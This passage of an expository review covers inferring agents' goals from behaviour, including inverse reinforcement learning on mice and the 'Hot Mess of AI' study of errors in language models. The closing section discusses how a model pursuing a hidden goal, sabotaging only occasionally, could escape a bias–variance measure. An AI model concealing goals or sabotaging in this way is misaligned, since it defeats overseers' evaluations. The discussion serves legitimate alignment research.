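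Bighashdel and colleagues tested this on simulated grids with between one and six true goals. Fixing the number at two or five made the results worse whenever the true number was different, while the flexible method was less sensitive to the true number. But the number it found depended on $\alpha$. In a test with three true goals, values between 0.5 and 1 worked best, while lower values produced fewer groups, higher values produced more, and both led to larger errors. The researchers could choose $\alpha$ well because they had created the goals themselves, but an observer of real mice would have to choose it without knowing the true goals.

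*A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* separates grouping the runs from inferring rewards, instead of alternating between them. In this 2026 paper, Mone, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert train a neural network to place similar runs close together, group the runs by similarity, and only then infer a reward function for each group. They report better grouping and better reward functions than an earlier method that needed the number of goals in advance. Separating the steps also makes it easier to tell which one failed. The disadvantage is that runs grouped by behaviour may not be grouped by goal. Two mice that want the same cheese but start at opposite ends of the maze may behave very differently, and a mouse that wants cheese may behave like one that wants warmth if the cheese and the warmth are in the same corner. Mone and colleagues count different strategies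 for the same task as separate groups, so the number of groups isn't necessarily the number of goals.

### Goals that change during a run

A thirsty mouse may look for water, drink, and then go home. Sorting whole runs by goal can't represent this, because different parts of the run serve different goals. Zhu and colleagues therefore let the goal change at any step, with a fixed probability for each switch from one goal to another. They use expectation-maximisation again, but calculate the probability of each goal at every step, taking into account what the animal did before and afterwards.

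They applied the method to mice that spent seven hours moving freely through a dark labyrinth with 127 locations. Ten of the mice had restricted access to water beforehand and ten did not. For the restricted mice, the method found one reward function that led to the water port and one that led back to the entrance. The researchers labelled these "thirsty" and "tired". "Thirsty" was more likely at the start of a run and gradually gave way to "tired". The other mice had little reason to look for water, and the method divided their behaviour into "exploring" and "tired".

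The two patterns fit what the experimenters did to the mice, which is some evidence that the method found real differences in motivation. But the labels are an interpretation. A mouse may stay near the entrance because it is tired or because it feels safer there, and the inferred reward function would be the same in both cases.

It is also unclear whether goals switch suddenly or change gradually. An earlier method by Ashwood and colleagues represents an animal's reward function as a blend whose weights change smoothly. Zhu and colleagues' method predicted the mice's behaviour better, and they suggest that sudden switches describe natural decisions better than smooth changes do. In their simulated grid, however, their method also performed better when there was only one goal, so no switching was possible. At least part of its advantage there came from how it computes rewards, so the comparison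 doesn't test only how goals change.

Fixed switching probabilities can't represent fatigue or satiation, because these depend on everything the animal has done so far. Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026), in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, replace the switching probabilities with a small neural network that summarises the history of the run. They tested it on a simulated agent that becomes more likely to give up its goal each time it runs into a barrier. The network's estimates followed the agent's hidden frustration, and the method was better than the version with fixed probabilities at recovering the agent's goal after it gave up.

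On the labyrinth data, Sheng and colleagues also report a better fit to runs held back for testing than a rival method that uses a short, fixed history. This comparison needs some caution because, as they describe the network, its input at each step in this experiment includes the action taken at that step. The network can therefore give more weight to whichever goal explains that action, which is easier than predicting the action in advance.

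### How many goals are there?

Zhu and colleagues found two goals in the water-restricted mice, while Sheng and colleagues describe three (water, home and exploration) for the same kind of mice in the same labyrinth, but neither number comes from behaviour alone.

Adding goals never makes the best possible fit worse. At one extreme, the observer can give every run its own reward function and explain each run perfectly, as Armstrong and Mindermann's greedy pair does for a single policy. Researchers therefore penalise extra goals. Zhu and colleagues use the *Bayesian information criterion*,

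$$\text{BIC} = m \ln n - 2 \ln L,$$

where $m$ is the number of parameters, $n$ the number of observations and $L$ the likelihood, and prefer the model with the lowest value. One more goal in the labyrinth adds a reward for each of four actions in 127 locations, or 508 parameters. With 10,000 observations, the extra goal must raise the log-likelihood by about 2,300 to be worthwhile. With 100,000, it must raise it by about 2,900, but an improvement of the same size per observation now adds up to ten times as much. If every mouse differs slightly from every other, the criterion will favour more and more goals as the record grows, without ever reaching a true number.

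The criterion can also leave the number of goals open. Zhu and colleagues studied nine mice that chose between two water spouts, only one of which gave water, and switched the rewarded side whenever a mouse had learned which one it was. Two and three goals both seemed reasonable by the criterion, and they chose three because the result was easier to interpret biologically. Sheng and colleagues also chose three for the labyrinth, partly because the task had two obvious destinations and partly to compare their results with earlier work. They add that the fit improved little beyond three.

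The mice in the spout experiment may have had the same goal during all three "intentions". In one, the mice stayed with a spout that had just given water and left one that hadn't, and were right 86% of the time. In another, which the researchers call disengaged, they chose almost at random after a mistake and were right 64% of the time. In the last, they changed sides after every choice and were right 56% of the time. A mouse that always wanted water but sometimes lost concentration or tested the other spout would make the same choices. The method assigns these periods different reward functions because it assumes that the mouse's errors always follow the same Boltzmann model, so it attributes any change in behaviour to a change of goal.

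Without an assumption about how long goals last, we can't even distinguish noise from a mixture. Suppose an agent in the 70/20/10 record draws a new goal before every choice, wanting A with probability 70%, B with 20% and C with 10%, and always takes what it wants. Two consecutive choices agree 54% of the time, as they do for one noisy agent that prefers A, and the two explanations give every possible sequence the same probability. Repetition can reveal a mixture only if each goal lasts for more than one choice. Sheng and colleagues build this assumption into their labyrinth analysis by penalising rapid switches between goals, and the strength of the penalty affects how they divide each run.

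How finely to divide behaviour also depends on what the observer calls a goal. Sheng and colleagues applied their method to recordings of people operating a robot arm by remote control and found four phases: approach, grasp, carry and idle. Each operator probably had one goal, such as putting a cup on a shelf, and the phases were steps towards it. Four reward functions may be useful for teaching a robot to grasp, but one is enough to explain why the cup is on the shelf. Zhu and colleagues consider it an advantage that researchers can set the number themselves and so choose the level of detail.

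Similarly, we can describe the thirsty mouse as having two goals or one goal that takes its thirst into account. If the state includes thirst, a single reward function can assign a high reward to water when the mouse is thirsty and to home when it isn't. The two descriptions make different predictions only if the mouse plans ahead. A mouse with a single goal of this kind would drink before a long trip because it expects to become thirsty, whereas the mouse in Zhu and colleagues' model acts at each step as though its present goal will never change.

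## Which further observations narrow down the goal?

To test whether the thirsty mouse has one goal or two, an experimenter could put a long dry passage between the water port and home and see whether the mouse drinks extra before setting out. Another hundred runs through the old labyrinth wouldn't show which explanation is right, because both fit those runs equally well.

Besides changing the surroundings, an observer can compare several agents with the same goal, ask which runs were better, or watch an agent that is still learning. Each kind of evidence removes some ambiguities but requires its own assumptions. Most of the methods below also assume that the observer knows the agent's planner, which turns its goal into behaviour. Without that knowledge, the observer could explain any behaviour, in any number of environments, by choosing a suitable planner.

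### Moving the walls of the maze

New environments can distinguish between goals that produce the same behaviour in one maze, though they can't determine the units of reward. In an example from Amin and Singh, an agent always takes the shortest route to a square x. Another square, y, lies on one of those routes, so the agent may want only x, or it may want both and like x more. The agent's behaviour in a second maze shows that y is rewarding too. In a third maze, the agent goes to y when y is at most 4 steps away and x is at least 11.

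The third maze also shows roughly how much the agent values y relative to x. With a discount factor of 0.8, preferring y at 4 steps to x at 11 means that y is worth at least $0.8^7$, or 21%, of x's value. If the agent switched to x when x was 10 steps away, y would be worth at most 26% of x's value.

An experimenter who could make any action lead anywhere would need only about 21 environments to find the reward of every square in a 100-square maze to within 0.01, on a scale where the worst square is 0 and the best is 1. Amin and Singh first pair up the squares and let the agent either stay or move to the partner square. Each such environment halves the number of candidates for the best square, so seven are enough to find it, and another seven find the worst. At every other square, the agent then chooses between staying and a gamble that leads to the best square or the worst one. If it stays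 when the chance of the best square is 25% but gambles when the chance is 50%, its present square is worth between 0.25 and 0.5. Each environment of this kind halves the possible range at every one of these squares, so seven give the required precision. The number of environments grows only with the logarithm of the number of squares and of the precision.

The procedure relies on an agent that never makes mistakes. Suppose a mouse treats a 30% chance as if it were 40%. It will be indifferent between a 30% gamble and a square worth 0.4, so the experimenter will record that square as worth 0.3, and repeating the gamble will give the same wrong figure.

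Real experimenters can move a maze's walls, but they can't make a step in one corner end in another. Given such limits, Amin and Singh propose choosing the maze that is guaranteed to rule out the most remaining reward functions, whatever the agent does. This greedy rule looks only one maze ahead, but with somewhat more mazes it does nearly as well as the best possible plan. This is because the same maze never rules out more reward functions late in a series than it would have at the start.

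One experiment compared a greedy rule for choosing mazes with two ways of choosing them at random. Simulated agents moved through mazes of 100 squares, where one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. With the best single maze tried, the largest error in any square's inferred reward was above 5. After 25 mazes, it was 0.27 with the greedy rule and 0.97 with the better random method. An error of 0.97 is almost as large as the smaller rewards, so random mazes could still leave the observer unsure which squares the agent cared about.

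### When are two environments enough?

An observer who can't choose the environments may still see agents pursue the same goal in two different environments. Cao and colleagues worked out when such observations determine the reward function of agents that follow the maximal causal entropy model. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives a version of this condition that a computer can check.

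In a single environment, the observer can assign any value $v(s)$ to each state and find a reward function that fits the policy:

$$R(s,a) = \alpha \ln \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s').$$

The freedom to choose $v$ is potential shaping again. A second environment gives a second formula, with its own policy, transitions, discount factor and unknown values, and both formulas must yield the same rewards. For a maze with 100 squares and four moves, this makes 400 equations in 200 unknowns. Some equations may follow from others, so the observer has to find the rank of the system, which is the number of independent equations. The equations always leave one unknown free, because adding a constant to every reward changes no behaviour. The reward function is therefore determined up to an additive constant exactly when the rank is 199, or $2|S|-1$ for $|S|$ states.

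Cao and colleagues give an equivalent condition that explains why this works. If behaviour in one environment does not reveal a change to the reward because it is shaping, the same change must not also be shaping in the other environment, unless it only adds a constant. For instance, behaviour at a discount factor of 0.9 does not reveal the potential of 1,000 on a middle state, but an observer who has also watched a more patient agent take the detour can rule it out.

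Changing only the discount factor can be enough to narrow down the goal, provided that the agent's actions differ sufficiently in where they lead. The observer might compare patient and impatient people who want the same thing. An experimenter could also make a single animal effectively less patient by randomly ending some of its runs early. If the animal correctly accounts for this, a 5% chance of ending after each step lowers its effective discount factor from 0.95 to about 0.90.

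Rolland and colleagues checked these conditions in simulations. In all 100 randomly generated pairs of 18-state environments, the rank was the required 35. On a grid of 100 squares, they recovered the rewards up to a constant from agents that slipped at two different rates, and again from agents with two different discount factors. With real data, an observer has to estimate the transitions, and a small error can make a system that fails the rank condition appear to meet it. They therefore give a safety margin that grows with the error in the estimates.

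Observing an agent in more environments cannot fully identify its reward function if part of the state changes independently of the agent's actions. For example, if every route to work is equally sunny, records of a commuter's journeys won't show whether the commuter enjoys sunshine. An observer can predict the journeys without knowing this, but would need to know it to advise the commuter on whether to move to a sunnier city. Rolland and colleagues prove that an observer can predict behaviour correctly in a new environment if watching an agent there would add nothing to what the earlier environments have shown. On a grid with changing winds, observing four agents that faced different wind patterns was enough for correct prediction, although the reward function remained ambiguous.

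Their simulated company, which decides how much to invest while its productivity varies randomly, gives a similar result. Observing it at two levels of volatility gave a rank of 552, short of the 799 needed for full identification, yet the inferred rewards led to the right decisions at a third, much higher level. When the observer also knew that the reward was a weighted sum of sales, capital and investment, the observations fully determined the weights. But all these simulated agents followed the entropy model exactly. The results extend to a wider family of noise models, though Rolland and colleagues leave open whether that family describes people any better.

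### When the observer is part of the environment

If an agent reacts to others, the observer may need to vary its own behaviour. Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026), in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, study rangers who want to predict where poachers will go. The rangers commit to a patrol, and the poachers respond with Boltzmann noise.

Suppose the rangers split their time equally between a northern and a southern site, and the poachers also visit both equally often. The poachers may not care where they go, or they may value the northern site at 4 when it is unguarded and −4 when it is guarded, and the southern site at 1 and −1. Under the even patrol, each site is worth zero on average in both cases, so both explanations predict the same visits however long we observe them. If the rangers spend 75% of their time in the north, indifferent poachers will still divide their visits equally.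 With $\beta = 1$, poachers with the second set of values will go south 92% of the time.

Bergerault and colleagues prove that in some games no amount of data from one fixed patrol can guarantee a good plan for the rangers. Their algorithm starts with a set of varied patrols. In each later round, it chooses the patrol that should yield the most information about the poachers' rewards, then updates its estimate from their response. The rangers' loss from acting on the estimate shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, so halving it takes four times as much data. No method can do substantially better in the worst case.

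In simulations of an anti-poaching game, the algorithm matched or beat every alternative, including methods that observed the players at a known equilibrium. The guarantee requires an opening phase that becomes very long when the poachers rarely make mistakes. It also assumes that the rangers know how noisy the poachers' choices are and which features of a site matter to the poachers.

### Several imperfect demonstrators

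An observer who can't change the environment may still have records of several agents with the same goal and different weaknesses. Kim and colleagues assume that the observer can put a limit on how badly each one performs. If demonstrator $k$ loses at most $\varepsilon_k$ compared with the best policy, the reward function has to satisfy

$$\max_{\pi} \bar J(\pi) - \bar J(\pi_k) \le \varepsilon_k,$$

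where $\bar J$ is the expected return multiplied by $1-\gamma$, which makes it an average reward per step. To fix the scale, they also require that no reward is negative and that all rewards sum to 1. The feasible reward set consists of the reward functions that satisfy every demonstrator's constraint.

With a single state and three actions, the calculation is easy to follow. Let $w$ be a number at least as large as each of the three rewards. One demonstrator always takes A and is at most 0.1 below the best, and another always takes B and is at most 0.3 below it. Each contributes one linear constraint:

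$$w - R(A) \le 0.1, \qquad w - R(B) \le 0.3.$$

| Rewards for A, B, C | Loss from always taking A | Loss from always taking B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0 | 0.7 | Excluded |
| 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | Kept |
| 0.35, 0.2, 0.45 | 0.1 | 0.25 | Kept |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0 | 0 | Kept |

The demonstrator who takes B is useful because their limited loss shows that A can't be far better than B. But C is the best action in the third row, although nobody took it. Equal rewards also remain possible, and no further constraint of this kind could rule them out, because nobody can lose anything under them. In larger environments, the observer replaces $w$ with one unknown value per state. Each demonstrator still adds a single linear constraint, so standard software for linear problems can search the set.

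Adding a demonstrator can shrink the set but never enlarge it. Theorem 3.5 shows that the set must shrink if the new demonstrator's error limit is smaller than the share of its time spent on state-action pairs that no earlier demonstrator visited, divided by the number of pairs the earlier demonstrators did visit. In the example, a third demonstrator who always takes C meets this condition if its limit is below 1/2. The condition is stricter than necessary, since an exact condition in the paper's appendix shows that any limit below 0.65 would shrink the set.

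Theorem 3.6 bounds how much the truly best policy could lose under any reward function left in the set. The loss is at most a demonstrator's error limit plus the difference between the demonstrator's occupancies and those of the best policy. The bound also holds for an average of several demonstrators. If always taking A is truly best, the first demonstrator's occupancies match the best policy's and its error limit is 0.1, so the loss is at most 0.1. The third row of the table has a loss of exactly 0.1.

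Sometimes no demonstrator behaves like the best policy. Suppose a demonstrator alternates evenly between A and B and loses at most 0.05 on average. Theorem 3.6 then gives a useless bound of 1.05. But half of the demonstrator's choices are A, so A can be at most 0.1 worse than the best action, or those choices alone would push the average loss above 0.05. Theorem 3.7 is meant to capture this advantage of covering the right actions. It limits the loss to $\delta$ if, for every reward function under which the best policy would lose more than $\delta$, some demonstrator rules that function out. The demonstrator must come within $\delta$ of its error limit under some reward function that makes the best policy optimal, and the change from that reward function to the one being ruled out must favour the best policy over the demonstrator.

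As published, the condition fails for any small $\delta$. If a reward function rewards only actions the best policy never takes, that policy gets zero reward, so switching to that function can't favour the best policy over any demonstrator. The proof also works if the switch merely leaves the best policy and the demonstrator equal, but then at least one demonstrator must have an error limit of $\delta$ or less. Wide coverage therefore can't make up for loose error limits, though it can make up for unusual behaviour.

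Poiani and colleagues had already shown in 2024 that imperfect demonstrators reduce ambiguity. According to Kim and colleagues, the 2024 analysis also needs an optimal demonstrator. In the example, knowing that always taking A is optimal would exclude the third row of the table, and the demonstrator who takes B would then show how far B can fall below A.

### Can many careless demonstrators outvote a careful one?

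Maximum-entropy methods look for rewards that make the whole record likely, so the majority's choices strongly affect the result. Suppose there are two actions, and one demonstrator takes A 99% of the time and loses at most 0.01, while three others always take B and may lose any amount. If the observer assumes $\beta = 1$ for everybody, it gives B the largest reward the scale allows, because B accounts for 75% of the choices. In the feasible set, B can be better than A by at most about 0.01, because the careful demonstrator's constraint holds regardless of how many careless ones there are. Proposition 3.9 generalises this example. Even if the observer uses a lower $\beta$ for demonstrators with looser limits, enough of them can still reverse the result.

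The proposition makes the same claim about methods that learn from rankings, but its example is less convincing. One demonstrator always takes the best action, two nearly always take a middling one, and a fourth always takes the worst. The method is given only the comparisons that place each of the first three above the fourth, and it ranks the middling action highest. Adding the two comparisons that place the first demonstrator above the second and third would put the best action first.

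In Kim and colleagues' main experiment, simulated demonstrators crossed a grid of 400 squares with 20 portals that could serve as shortcuts. When each new demonstrator knew one more portal than the last, the loss of the optimal policy under the inferred rewards fell from 0.428 with one demonstrator to 0.002 with twenty, compared with a fall from 0.594 to 0.330 for a maximum-entropy method. When each demonstrator knew only one portal, a different one each time, the loss fell from 0.389 to 0.043, while the maximum-entropy method's loss fell only from 0.564 to 0.550.

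They also trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to score solutions to arithmetic problems that needed up to five calls to tools such as "add" and "divide". Each of five simulated demonstrators could use only one tool and wrote a placeholder for the others. With one demonstrator, the trained model scored a correct solution above one with a single wrong tool 64% of the time. With all five, it did so 75% of the time. The maximum-entropy version averaged 32%.

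Part of this advantage probably came from extra information. Kim and colleagues choose the reward function in the feasible set that most favours the demonstrators over a policy known to be bad. In the arithmetic task, the bad solutions consisted entirely of placeholders, so the comparison marked placeholders as mistakes. The maximum-entropy method had no examples of bad solutions.

### Where do the error limits come from?

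An observer must already know something about the reward function to state that somebody is at most 0.1 below the best. The limit might come from tasks with known rewards, from an exam or from an outside judge of the results. If no such source is available, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with generous limits and tightening them gradually, while checking how well the learned rewards perform and how badly they violate the constraints. They describe this as a practical heuristic and leave better methods to future work.

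Checking for contradictions won't reveal a limit that is too tight. Suppose the true rewards are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, so that always taking B loses 0.7. If the observer sets the limit at 0.3, the true rewards drop out of the set, but many others remain, including equal rewards, which would remain even if everybody's limit were zero. Checking performance works better, but requires someone to measure it by the true goal.

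Comparisons between demonstrators can supply some of the missing information. If the observer knows that always taking A is better than always taking B by at least 0.1, it can rule out equal rewards. These differences also add up. If a first demonstrator beats a second by 0.1 and the second beats a third by 0.2, the best and worst policies must differ by at least 0.3.

### Estimating each demonstrator's skill

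Beliaev and Pedarsani (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, try to infer how good each demonstrator is from the behaviour itself. Their method, IRLEED, gives demonstrator $i$ a precision $\beta_i$ and a personal bias $b_i$, which is added to the shared reward function $R$:

$$\pi_i(a \mid s) \propto \exp\big(\beta_i\, Q^S_{R+b_i}(s,a)\big).$$

The precision represents random slips, and the bias represents systematic misjudgements of what is worth doing. The algorithm predicts how each demonstrator would behave under the current estimates, compares this with their recorded behaviour, and adjusts the precision, the bias and the shared reward function. Demonstrators with a higher precision have more influence on the estimated reward function.

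Recorded behaviour isn't enough to determine how much of a demonstrator's apparent reward is shared and how much is personal. Suppose three demonstrators behave as though A were better than B by 1.4, 1.0 and 0.6. The shared difference may be 1.0, with biases of 0.4, 0 and −0.4, or it may be zero, with biases of 1.4, 1.0 and 0.6. Beliaev and Pedarsani acknowledge that the true reward function is one of many that fit equally well, and in the practical version of IRLEED they penalise large biases. In this example the penalty leads to an estimate of 1.0, the average, which is correct if the personal biases cancel out. If the three people overrate A by 0.8 on average, the true difference is only 0.2, but the estimate is still 1.0.

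Across 121 combinations of precision and bias in a simulated grid, IRLEED's policies earned on average 30% more reward than those of ordinary maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning. The researchers drew the biases at random around zero, which is the favourable case.

In the game Lunar Lander, with imprecise and biased demonstrators, IRLEED scored 1.34 times as much as the best demonstrator, while a method that treats all demonstrators alike scored 0.81 times as much. The two methods did equally well with good demonstrators. On two Atari games, adding recordings of human players to simulated expert play helped IRLEED more than the other methods, and it ended up 17% ahead of the method that treats all demonstrators alike.

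These scores measure how well the resulting policies perform. Outside the grid, Beliaev and Pedarsani didn't examine whether the inferred rewards were correct, and they offer no guarantee that IRLEED recovers the true rewards better than standard methods.

### Learning from rankings

An observer can use rankings to infer how to improve on the best demonstration. Suppose three mice bring home one, two and three pieces of cheese, and someone ranks the runs in that order. An observer who imitates the best mouse will stop at three pieces, but one who looks for a reward function that explains the ranking will probably conclude that more cheese is better and go for a fourth.

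This is the idea behind T-REX, which Brown and colleagues introduced in 2019. As Kim and colleagues describe it, the method adds up the rewards in each run and assumes that a judge prefers run $j$ to run $i$ with probability

$$P(j \text{ beats } i) = \frac{\exp(G_j)}{\exp(G_i) + \exp(G_j)},$$

where $G$ is the total reward of a run. It then chooses the rewards that make the observed ranking most likely. The judge must know the goal at least well enough to recognise a better attempt, though not well enough to make one. Rankings are less useful if the demonstrators are equally good at different things, like the ones who each knew a single portal.

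A later method by members of the same group, D-REX, makes its own rankings. It trains a policy to imitate the demonstrator, adds increasing amounts of random noise, and ranks the noisier runs lower. This works if noise makes the behaviour worse, but it fails for the person who prefers A and takes B 60% of the time because of temptation. Noise brings the choices closer to 50:50, so A is chosen more often in the noisier runs. D-REX would still rank those runs lower and infer that B is better.

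The theory behind these methods gives conditions under which a learner can do better than the demonstrators, but Kim and colleagues point out that it doesn't guarantee the learner recovers the rewards for which the best policy is optimal.

### Watching an agent learn

The behaviour of an agent that is still learning shows a direction of change, which an expert's behaviour no longer does. Suppose a mouse with an old habit takes action A 60% of the time, B 30% and C 10% on the first day, then 50%, 30% and 20% on the second. The shift from A to C suggests that the mouse has found C to be the best and A the worst. An observer who assumes that the mouse is Boltzmann-rational on the second day will instead conclude that A is best.

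To turn this into numbers, the observer needs a model of learning. A simple one multiplies the probability of each action by $\exp(\lambda Q)$ every day and rescales the results, where $\lambda$ is the speed of learning and $Q$ is the action's value under the old policy. Comparing two successive policies, $\pi_0$ and $\pi_1$, then gives

$$Q(a) - Q(b) = \frac{1}{\lambda}\left[\ln\frac{\pi_1(a)}{\pi_0(a)} - \ln\frac{\pi_1(b)}{\pi_0(b)}\right].$$

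With $\lambda = 1$, C is better than B by $\ln 2 = 0.69$, and B is better than A by $\ln 1.2 = 0.18$. The old habit doesn't affect the result because it influences both days equally. Once the mouse has finished learning and always takes C, its behaviour no longer shows that B is better than A.

A bias that affects the learning itself doesn't cancel out. If temptation makes B feel more rewarding each time the mouse takes it, the mouse will choose B more often and the observer will again mistake the temptation for a preference. The mouse may also take C more often because it is bored with A or because its goal has changed. Small changes are also hard to detect. The observer would need about 200 choices on each day to be reasonably confident that a fall from 60% to 50% wasn't due to chance.

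### What each kind of evidence requires

| Further observation | What it can settle | What the observer must assume |
|---|---|---|
| The same agent in chosen environments | Which of several goals explains behaviour that looked the same in one environment | A known planner, an unchanged goal and control over the environment |
| Agents with different transitions or discount factors | The reward function up to a constant, if the rank is high enough | A known planner, known transitions and a shared goal |
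| Responses to the observer's own changing policy | How the agent's rewards depend on what others do | A known level of noise and known relevant features |
| Imperfect demonstrators with error limits | Which goals would make some demonstrator worse than its limit allows | True limits and a shared goal, plus further evidence to exclude equal rewards |
| Demonstrators of unknown skill | Who is more precise, and what they seem to value in common | Personal biases that cancel out |
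| Ranked runs | What would improve on the best run | A judge who recognises better runs or, for automatic rankings, noise that makes behaviour worse |
| An agent that is still learning | Which actions it finds better, despite old habits | A known way of learning and an unchanged goal |

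## What do experiments on language models show about their goals?

Researchers can collect evidence from language models that is hard to get from a mouse. They can run the same model thirty times from the same starting point, change one square of a maze between runs, compare the model with an earlier version, and record its internal state at every step. But they still don't know how the model's errors arise, so they face the same problem of separating goals from errors.

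A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives every possible next token a score, and the software draws one with probability proportional to exp(score/temperature), where the temperature is a setting. This formula has the same form as Boltzmann rationality with a known $\beta$, except that the scores reflect how well each token continues the text, not how much the model values an outcome. A decision may also follow thousands of tokens of written reasoning, and one chance draw near the start can change the conclusion.

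### Splitting errors into bias and variance

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ask whether capable AI systems will fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by acting in ways that further no goal at all. The work came out of a fellowship programme at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. The researchers give a model the same task about 30 times and divide its error into two parts:

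$$\text{Error} = \text{Bias}^2 + \text{Variance}.$$

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much individual answers scatter around that average. *Error-incoherence* is the share of the error that comes from variance.

With four answer options, one version of the calculation writes A as (1, 0, 0, 0) and B as (0, 1, 0, 0), and then uses squared distances. If A is correct, three models might score as follows.

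| Answers over many runs | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| A 40%, and B, C and D 20% each | 1.2 | 0.48 | 0.72 | 0.6 |
| A 90%, B 10% | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.9 |

For multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues mainly use a version based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, but they found similar patterns with the others.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models, all from the first half of 2025. The tasks included science and general-knowledge questions, 500 real software problems, and questions about the model's own attitudes, such as whether it wants to survive. In every setting, error-incoherence was higher on questions that took the models longer to reason about. Because these questions were also harder, the researchers then compared runs on the same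 question. Runs with more reasoning than the median again had higher error-incoherence, although their accuracy was about the same.

Telling a model to reason for longer slightly reduced error-incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4. Averaging several of o4-mini's answers reduced it more, because the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers while the bias stayed the same. An agent that acts in the world usually can't repeat an action thirty times and average the results.

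The results for model size were less uniform. Larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence on easy questions but somewhat higher error-incoherence on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. In a separate test, the researchers trained small networks to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. Larger networks reduced bias faster than variance, so they learned the correct target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

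Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks will probably resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They make an exception for cases where the training objective is itself wrong. They believe their tasks had no serious problem of this kind, but worry that it would become the main source of error elsewhere as models improve.

### Does high variance mean that there is no goal?

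RobertM (2026) objects in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* that the measure shows only what share of a model's error is variance, not how large the error is. If the variance is 0.001 and the bias is 0.000001, nearly all the error is variance, but the model may still be very good at pursuing a harmful goal. A broken model that gives the same answer to everything counts as perfectly coherent. RobertM also considers the results on model size mixed at best. With Google's Gemma 3 models, for instance, error-incoherence fell as the models got larger on four of five groups of questions and rose slightly on the hardest.

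Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's authors, apologised for a hasty blog post about the results but defended the paper. He said that greater model size does not consistently reduce error-incoherence, and that its link with task length is extremely robust. He argued that a model with tiny bias would be reassuring because any wrong goal it pursued would differ between runs. He also argued that a deceptive model's hidden goal would show up as bias, since the model would consistently bring about the same unwanted outcome.

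This holds only if the model acts on its hidden goal in most runs. If the model in the last row of the table has B as a hidden goal and acts on it in one run out of ten, it may pursue B without error in those runs, but the measure still attributes 90% of its error to variance. The same is true of the coding tasks. If a share $p$ of runs fails a given test, the squared bias is $p^2$ and the variance is $p(1-p)$, so the error-incoherence for that test is $1-p$, which is the pass rate. A test that fails in one run out of ten therefore gets a value of 0.9 whether the failures are accidental or sabotage. If a model hides its goal in every test, it makes no errors there that could be divided into bias and variance.

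In a reply to RobertM, a member of the team accepted that "coherence" was too broad and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" instead. The paper now uses the narrower term "error-incoherence". The team member also noted that they had not studied whether errors *within* a run are correlated. An observer would need that evidence to distinguish one noisy policy from a mixture of policies, as with the mice that turned left or right at two junctions.

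Behaviour can also vary widely when the goal is steady but the problem is hard. A mouse that wants cheese in an unfamiliar maze may end up in a different dead end every day. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* similarly distinguishes three ways a language model can fail: it may forget an instruction during a long task, fail to look for information it needs, or weigh its values badly. Only the last concerns the goal. The post proposes testing for forgetting by repeating the instruction just before the decision and checking whether the model corrects itself. The post predicts that forgetting explains most of the variance but offers no data.

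The link between longer reasoning and more varied answers has another possible explanation. According to *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper*, a short argument may justify only one or two of the answer options, while a long one can make more of them seem plausible. The link would then come from the questions, whichever model answered them. Comparing runs on the same question doesn't rule this out.

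### Unable or not trying?

A model that fails to reach a goal may lack the ability or may not be pursuing the goal. In 2025, Everitt and colleagues proposed a measure of goal-directedness that accounts for the model's relevant abilities. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that they found the measure differed from plain performance and carried over from one task to another.

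Suppose a model finds a key in 90% of trials when that is the whole task, and opens a door in 90% of trials when it starts with the key. If it used both abilities fully and its failures were independent, it would find the key and open the door in 81% of trials. If it succeeds in only 50%, the 31-point shortfall suggests that it isn't using all of its ability.

But the combined task may need an ability that neither part tested, such as remembering what the key is for. The ability tests also record only behaviour. If the model didn't try hard to find the key in the first test, the observer would underestimate its ability and then conclude that it was doing its best in the combined task. This is the planner-reward problem, because the observer can measure ability only by assuming that the model wants to succeed in at least some of the tests.

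Arghal and colleagues studied a model's internals as well as its behaviour. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small open model from OpenAI, a complete text map of a maze and told it to reach a goal square, one move at a time. The share of optimal moves fell from 97% in mazes 7 squares wide to 79% in mazes 15 squares wide. Rotating or reflecting a maze, or swapping its start and goal, made no significant difference, so the model wasn't just favouring one direction.

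Some of the model's mistakes were systematic, however. In mazes that contained a key but no door, it picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves went towards the key. An observer using ordinary inverse reinforcement learning would infer that the key is rewarding. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model may instead associate keys with progress in games. The moves are consistent with either a reward for the key or a bias in the model's planning. If the model stopped favouring the key after researchers renamed it, a planning bias would be more likely.

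To find out how the model represented each maze, the researchers trained a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts the contents of each square from the model's internal activity. The probe identified about 70% of squares correctly. It usually placed the model and the goal near their true positions but often got the walls wrong. The researchers then worked out the best moves on this decoded map. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right on the decoded one, which suggests that many failures came from a poor map rather than from not pursuing the goal.

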